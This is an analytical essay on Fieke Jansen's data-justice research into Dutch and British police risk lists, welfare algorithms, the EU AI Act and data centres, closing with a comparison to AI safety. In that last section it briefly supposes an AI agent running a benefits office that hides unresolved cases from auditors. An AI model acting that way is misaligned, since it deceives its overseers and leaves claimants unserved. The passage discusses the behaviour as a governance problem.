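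A racial justice advocate described her first meeting with digital rights campaigners, where she and one other person were the only people of colour. When a man said that the subject opened "all sorts of doors" for discussing racism with the police, she wondered what he thought communities had been doing for forty years. She did not want to go back. Jansen writes that such encounters make advocates feel like outsiders in their own struggle and leave them with the work of teaching others about racism. But the advocates could not just leave, because they needed people who understood the technology. No one from the privacy or human rights side told Jansen that they similarly needed racial justice groups. Some advocates newer to these discussions had found them open and welcoming.

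These accounts are good evidence of how advocates experience their field, but weaker evidence about funders and courts. Jansen did not count grants or rulings. The legal practitioner's explanation was that judges choose whichever argument is easiest to decide, which is different from a preference for technology. Jansen's sample may also reflect the hierarchy she describes. Most of the twelve organisations she names among her civic actors work on digital or human rights, and only the European Network Against Racism focuses mainly on racism, though she also interviewed community organisers and other individuals.

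### Reform and resistance

The lenses also lead to different demands. Reform means making a system less harmful while accepting its basic terms, while resistance means refusing the system or the institution behind it. Digital rights groups were moving towards resistance on facial recognition, and one advocate said practically everybody now agreed on calling for a ban. Racial justice advocates often went further and questioned the police as an institution. One asked why a force that cared about violent crime would not concentrate on domestic abuse and sexual violence.

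Few critics were in a position to refuse everything. A human rights advocate pointed out that registered charities face limits on political activity, and others found it easier to ask for a moratorium than a ban. Some anti-racist groups had learned to argue from data protection law because it caused less offence than an accusation of racism.

An anti-discrimination advocate told Jansen that she campaigned for safeguards because they might reduce rights violations now, but feared she was only protecting "some safeguards" while being trapped in a process that normalised institutional racism. A digital rights advocate had seen a similar problem with facial recognition. When campaigners publicised its errors on some groups of people, police responded by investing in more accurate surveillance.

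In the West Midlands, an independent ethics committee questioned the use of stop-and-search records, in which people of colour are over-represented, and the model no longer includes them. This benefited people whom officers had stopped without good reason. The project still went ahead, and an adviser to the elected commissioner who oversees the force worried that more efficient tools would only speed up punishment. Jansen cannot show whether the committee's approval also made the model harder to oppose.

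Reform does not always protect a system. Amsterdam's bias tests on Smart Check, a reformist measure, gave the city grounds to abandon the model. Refusal is also risky, because campaigners who demand a ban and lose may leave people subject to an unimproved system. Jansen's sympathies are with resistance, although the yearly publication she proposed in 2019 was itself a reform.

### Data legitimacy

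Jansen connects her interviews with police to those with their critics through a model by the criminologists Anthony Bottoms and Justice Tankebe. They treat legitimacy as an exchange in which police claim a right to their power, various publics respond, and police sometimes have to answer. Outside bodies such as ministries can also endorse or reject the claim. Jansen uses the term "data legitimacy" for the part data plays in this exchange.

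Police use data systems to present themselves as modern and competent. Ministers encourage this, as the British Home Office did when it invested in police data during years of austerity. Because critics raise several complaints at once, police have some choice about which to answer, and they tend to choose those they can meet with safeguards or better explanations. Practitioners working on facial recognition, for example, thought people objected because they lacked information. Safeguards and explanations don't resolve the complaint that police treat black neighbourhoods as criminal, so police respond to it less.

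The claim about selective answers has good support, because Jansen heard both the complaints and the police responses. She has less evidence that data systems make police more legitimate. Officers believed visible technology would increase public trust, but she did not ask the public whether it had.

### What listening could not settle

Following Young, Jansen listened to social movements to learn what injustice consists of. Their claims did not amount to "one theory of data justice or even shared principles of justice". This strengthens the objection about criteria, because Jansen was left with a range of claims and no agreed way to rank them.

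Placing data at the centre of research can also make it seem more important than race, class or gender. Jansen acknowledges this risk in her own work, and her interviewees criticised digital rights groups for something similar. She concludes that data justice works best as a lens for seeing both the harm that data systems do and the complaints that a debate about data pushes aside. But she also writes that centring any claim will displace another. If so, centring race will displace other claims too, and she needs a reason to accept that. Her reason seems to be that the advocates who use the race lens work closest to the people whom police target, but she does not weigh this against the other claims.

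Jansen turned to advocates instead of interviewing people in targeted communities as a group. The Data Justice Project had promised in its outline of the research, *Law enforcement and policing*, to cover the "concrete experiences and practices of particular communities". Jansen explains that most of the systems were at an early stage and many were not yet in use, so few people could have described their effects. She also did not want to enter communities briefly just to extract knowledge from them. She admits that her choice gave advocates power over how injustice was defined, and she recommends that later researchers work alongside targeted communities for longer.

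The first reason is sound for ProKid-23 or the Hampshire model, but not for the Top 600, which had been running for about eight years when her interviews began. The second is a serious ethical reason, and a doctoral student may not have the years such work takes. Still, the choice matters more for her than for most researchers, because her method's authority comes from listening to those affected. The thesis is reliable on what advocates argue and how their arguments compete. Jansen warns that findings from a few projects, many of them pilots, may not hold in other places or later years.

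The omission leaves a gap in her account of the Top 600 in particular. Her slides mention anecdotal evidence that debt relief was often crucial for people on the list. But a community organiser who spoke to her about such programmes in general saw their offers of help as a means of control. The men on the list and their families could have told her which description was closer to their experience.

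## What this asks of AI governance and how it differs from AI safety

Jansen's advice on European policy takes up one sentence near the end of her thesis. She writes that governments should stop encouraging experiments on people who depend on public authorities for their livelihoods, and should not count on safeguards to limit the damage. They should proceed with caution and listen to the people who will be most affected. This goes against much of what the European Commission was doing. As Jansen describes it, the Commission saw public bodies both as a source of data for a European AI industry and as likely customers for its products. A welfare office that tried out a model was therefore also helping the industry, regardless of how the trial affected claimants.

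Officials often consult people only after choosing a system, when the remaining choices concern variables, thresholds and oversight. Jansen would have them consult people while they can still decide to build nothing. Amsterdam's Participation Council told the city to stop Smart Check about three years into the project. Under Jansen's approach, the city would have involved the council earlier, but she doesn't say whether the people most affected should be able to veto a system or only give their views, as the council did.

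A strict rule against experiments would also make it harder for cities to find out that a system works badly, as Amsterdam did by running Smart Check on real applications. A city could reduce the risk by testing a model on past cases, or on new ones without letting caseworkers see the scores. Jansen's objection is much stronger against pilots in which officials act on the output.

### What listening took in Amsterdam

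Jansen's later work on another Amsterdam list gives a better idea of what listening involves. From 2015 the city selected children and young adults whose behaviour worried it or the police for a programme called the Top400, and intervened in their lives for at least two years. Like the Top 600, the programme mixed help with control. In her part of *People's Practices in the Face of Data Power*, by Crooks, D'Ignazio and colleagues, Jansen writes that the city used two data models to select more than 300 of these young people between 2016 and 2019. One model, ProkidPlus, accounted for 125 who had been in contact with the police but had not been arrested or charged. The city advised civil servants not to use the word "algorithm" or the name Prokid when explaining a child's selection.

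The documentary maker Nirit Peled had been working on the Top400 for more than four years when she met Jansen in 2020. Officials would not go on the record. Mothers feared that speaking publicly would bring reprisals, and young men who had left the programme wanted nothing more to do with it. Peled, Jansen and a human rights lawyer then analysed more than 2,000 pages obtained through freedom of information requests. When they published their findings in November 2022, alongside Peled's film, the families got some recognition, but Mayor Halsema rejected their claims.

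Jansen concludes that data literacy, or lessons in how data systems work, would not have been enough for these families. They needed what she calls collective agency, where people with different skills investigate a problem and work together on a solution. The project partly fills the gap her thesis left, because it started from what families said. It also shows that her advice is hard to put into practice. A city cannot spend years with a film-maker on every proposed system, and people who fear an authority are unlikely to accept its invitation to a meeting.

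### The institutions this would need

In *Governing AI and the democratisation of governance*, Hintz (2025) considers how institutions could do some of this work routinely. He welcomes the four benchmarks of Taylor and colleagues, to which he is responding, but wants citizens to have more control at every level, from the decision to deploy a particular system to the norms behind policy. One way to give them more control is a citizens' jury or assembly, in which a group of people hears from experts, deliberates and makes recommendations.

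The Data Justice Lab studied such exercises in the UK. People without expertise discussed AI in enough depth to recommend policies, and some of their recommendations influenced decisions. But participants usually had no power to decide. The organisers framed the discussions, and some steered them towards accepting the use of data.

Hintz describes another weakness of juries in his part of the chapter by Crooks and colleagues. Organisers often recruit a cross-section of society, so a jury may include few people from the groups most affected. Suppose 400 people in a city of 900,000 are on a police list. Even a jury of 1,000 people drawn at random would on average include fewer than one of them. Hintz wants mechanisms that give particular weight to marginalised groups' views, but he does not say who should prevail if the jury approves a system and those most affected oppose it. He also expects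 campaigns and community activism to remain necessary, which seems right, since the Top400 families were heard through a film and a report.

### The EU AI Act as a test

By the time Jansen finished her thesis, European campaigners were calling for both safeguards and bans, including a ban on facial recognition. She cites a response of 21 April 2021 by the digital rights group Access Now, which complained that the EU was taking only "minimal steps" against harmful AI. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, includes some bans, but those on police uses of AI are narrow. They have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

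The EU AI Act bans police from using AI to predict whether someone will commit an offence if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in crime if that assessment rests on verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. They may also use it to predict where crime will occur, as long as they do not profile individuals. The Act does not cover uses purely for national security.

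The Top 600 would probably have fallen outside this ban because it relied on arrests and convictions, and it might not have counted as AI, since it mostly applied fixed criteria. ProkidPlus is a less clear case because officials had fewer facts about actual crimes. The ban should apply if ProkidPlus's score alone had marked a child as a likely offender, but might not if officials had also weighed other evidence, which the Commission's guidelines require to be real and substantial. The word "solely" gives police an obvious reason to add a human reviewer. A reviewer who looks properly at each case would protect some people, but would not address a mother's objection that the city should not keep such a list.

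The ban on police biometrics is also narrow. In another post in the same series, the Future of Privacy Forum explains that the ban applies only when police identify people remotely, in real time, in a publicly accessible space and for law enforcement. Catch, the Dutch system for searching stored photographs, appears to fall outside the ban. Police may still use real-time identification to prevent an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack. They may also use it to look for suspects in listed offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years, according to the text of the law in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*.

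Police who rely on an exception must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and normally register the system. The Act's preamble (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) adds that the reference database of people should be appropriate for each use. This at least covers the watch list, which Jansen's group in Seville had taken as given, but "appropriate" is vague.

Systems that are not banned are usually "high-risk", and their providers and users must meet requirements such as human oversight. These were due to apply from August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the category that includes police risk scores, because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply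 by 2 August 2030.

In December 2026, a police force can use a risk score that falls outside the ban without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, though data protection and discrimination law still apply. But Jansen advises authorities to wait if the safeguards are not ready, especially when the people they would score cannot opt out. The Future of Privacy Forum gives an example of what waiting might prevent. The Dutch probation service was using OxRec, an algorithm that estimates the risk of reoffending, about 44,000 times a year when an investigation found that it misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases. The justice ministry told the service to adjust it or stop using it.

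Jansen might also welcome a provision in the July amendment that lets organisations using high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This could make it easier to test a police system for ethnic bias. In 2019 she also wanted police to tell residents what they find, which the amendment does not require. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Lawmakers were responding to people, mostly women, whom such systems had already harmed, so they can evidently start from the harm and ban a use outright when they want to.

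### From police lists to data centres

Jansen has since applied these questions to the buildings and machines that AI runs on. In *Predatory Delay and Other Myths of "Sustainable AI"*, Jansen and Thorne (2024) argue that AI's use of fossil fuels and water is a matter of environmental justice and democratic participation, "not an engineering problem to be solved". The argument resembles Jansen's case against relying on fairer algorithms. Newer chips may use less energy per calculation, but they perform more calculations and so use more in total. Data centres also reserve more capacity on the electricity grid than they need, which keeps other users off it. Jansen and Thorne want the communities affected to help decide how resources are shared and which technologies they accept. In Amsterdam, Jansen's lab joined a coalition against a plan for three data-centre towers. She told the University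 of Amsterdam that the towers could use as much electricity as all the city's households. The coalition sought legal advice on whether the permit procedure was lawful.

Her work with Niels ten Oever goes further and questions whether computing needs to grow at all. Their chapter *More Compute for a Burning Planet?* (2026) argues that the state should use its economic power to keep AI infrastructure within planetary boundaries. For *Infrastructural Ruptures* (2025), Jansen, ten Oever and colleagues asked experts to design AI infrastructure on the assumption that resources were scarce. The experts moved from wanting greener data centres to wanting a different industry. The exercise shows what experts propose once they accept scarcity, but not whether they should accept it, and it did not include people who live near data centres. Jansen took the same theme to a wider audience in April 2026,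 in a lecture on AI's demand for computing power and the planet's finite resources (Waag Futurelab, *Re-watch the State of the Internet 2026 with Fieke Jansen*, 2026).

### The comparison with AI safety

AI safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from AI systems, including misuse and loss of human control. Jansen does not appear to have written about human extinction or about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. Any account of how she differs from AI safety is therefore an inference from her work on policing and infrastructure. The UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out safety concerns in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which his office published on 30 November 2026. He called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction.

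The two positions disagree about what the harm is, who counts and who decides, which are questions much like Fraser's. Burnham fears a system that escapes human direction, whereas Jansen studied systems that did roughly what officials wanted and found that this was often the problem. Work on loss of control treats everyone as a potential victim, including people not yet born. Jansen starts with particular people, such as the young men on a list, and would probably distrust talk of a danger to all humanity, much as Dencik distrusted the idea that surveillance affects everyone alike.

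Burnham relies on agreement between governments to make decisions, while Jansen relies on affected groups and the movements that speak for them. Jansen's position has shifted somewhat. She is wary of the state in her police research, but in her work on data centres she sees it as the main body that can restrain companies. She could reconcile the two by saying that the state should act under pressure from those affected, but a government strong enough to refuse a data centre is also strong enough to impose a risk score.

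Jansen's approach is most vulnerable where a danger has no present victims. Suppose a city lets an AI agent run its benefits office, and the agent, trained to close cases quickly, learns to hide unresolved cases from auditors. Before deployment there is no injured group to listen to, and past injustice in the benefits system gives little warning of this behaviour, so someone has to test the agent itself. The same is true of a model that could help a terrorist make a pathogen, where the victims might be anyone.

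Jansen could reply that people in institutions decide to deploy such systems, and that her account of police who adopt technology to look competent may also fit companies and ministries. This is a good explanation of why they take risks, but it offers no way to detect deception in a model. Her work on data centres has a similar weakness. Tsui and Martin (2026) argue in *The earthly limits of data centre resistance* that even the possibility of data centres in space shows the limits of resistance based on what people nearby experience.

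The best objection to the safety side is that "human control" doesn't specify which humans. People controlled the Top400 throughout. Officials set it up, chose the models and decided what to tell parents, and the mayor defended the programme. More reliable AI would have given those officials more control without giving the mothers any more. Safety researchers can fairly answer that democratic control requires technical control, because no council or court can stop a system that nobody can stop. But technical control is not enough, and an agreement that secured only that would leave the Top400 as it was.

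Jansen's politics of injustice also suggests that a debate about future AI may push aside complaints about present policing, as a debate about privacy did. A focus on present complaints could likewise push aside the interests of people not yet born, who have no movement of their own.

The two sides could still agree on a good deal. Burnham's proposal for an international compact includes independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Jansen needed freedom of information requests to learn how Amsterdam had selected children, so she has good reason to want outsiders to have access before anyone is harmed. Both sides also need someone with the power to stop a deployment, as Groot Wassink stopped Smart Check.

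Jansen and a safety evaluator would probably disagree about the grounds for stopping an AI system. The evaluator would stop one that behaved dangerously or that its operators could not control. Jansen would also want people to be able to stop one that worked exactly as its operators intended.
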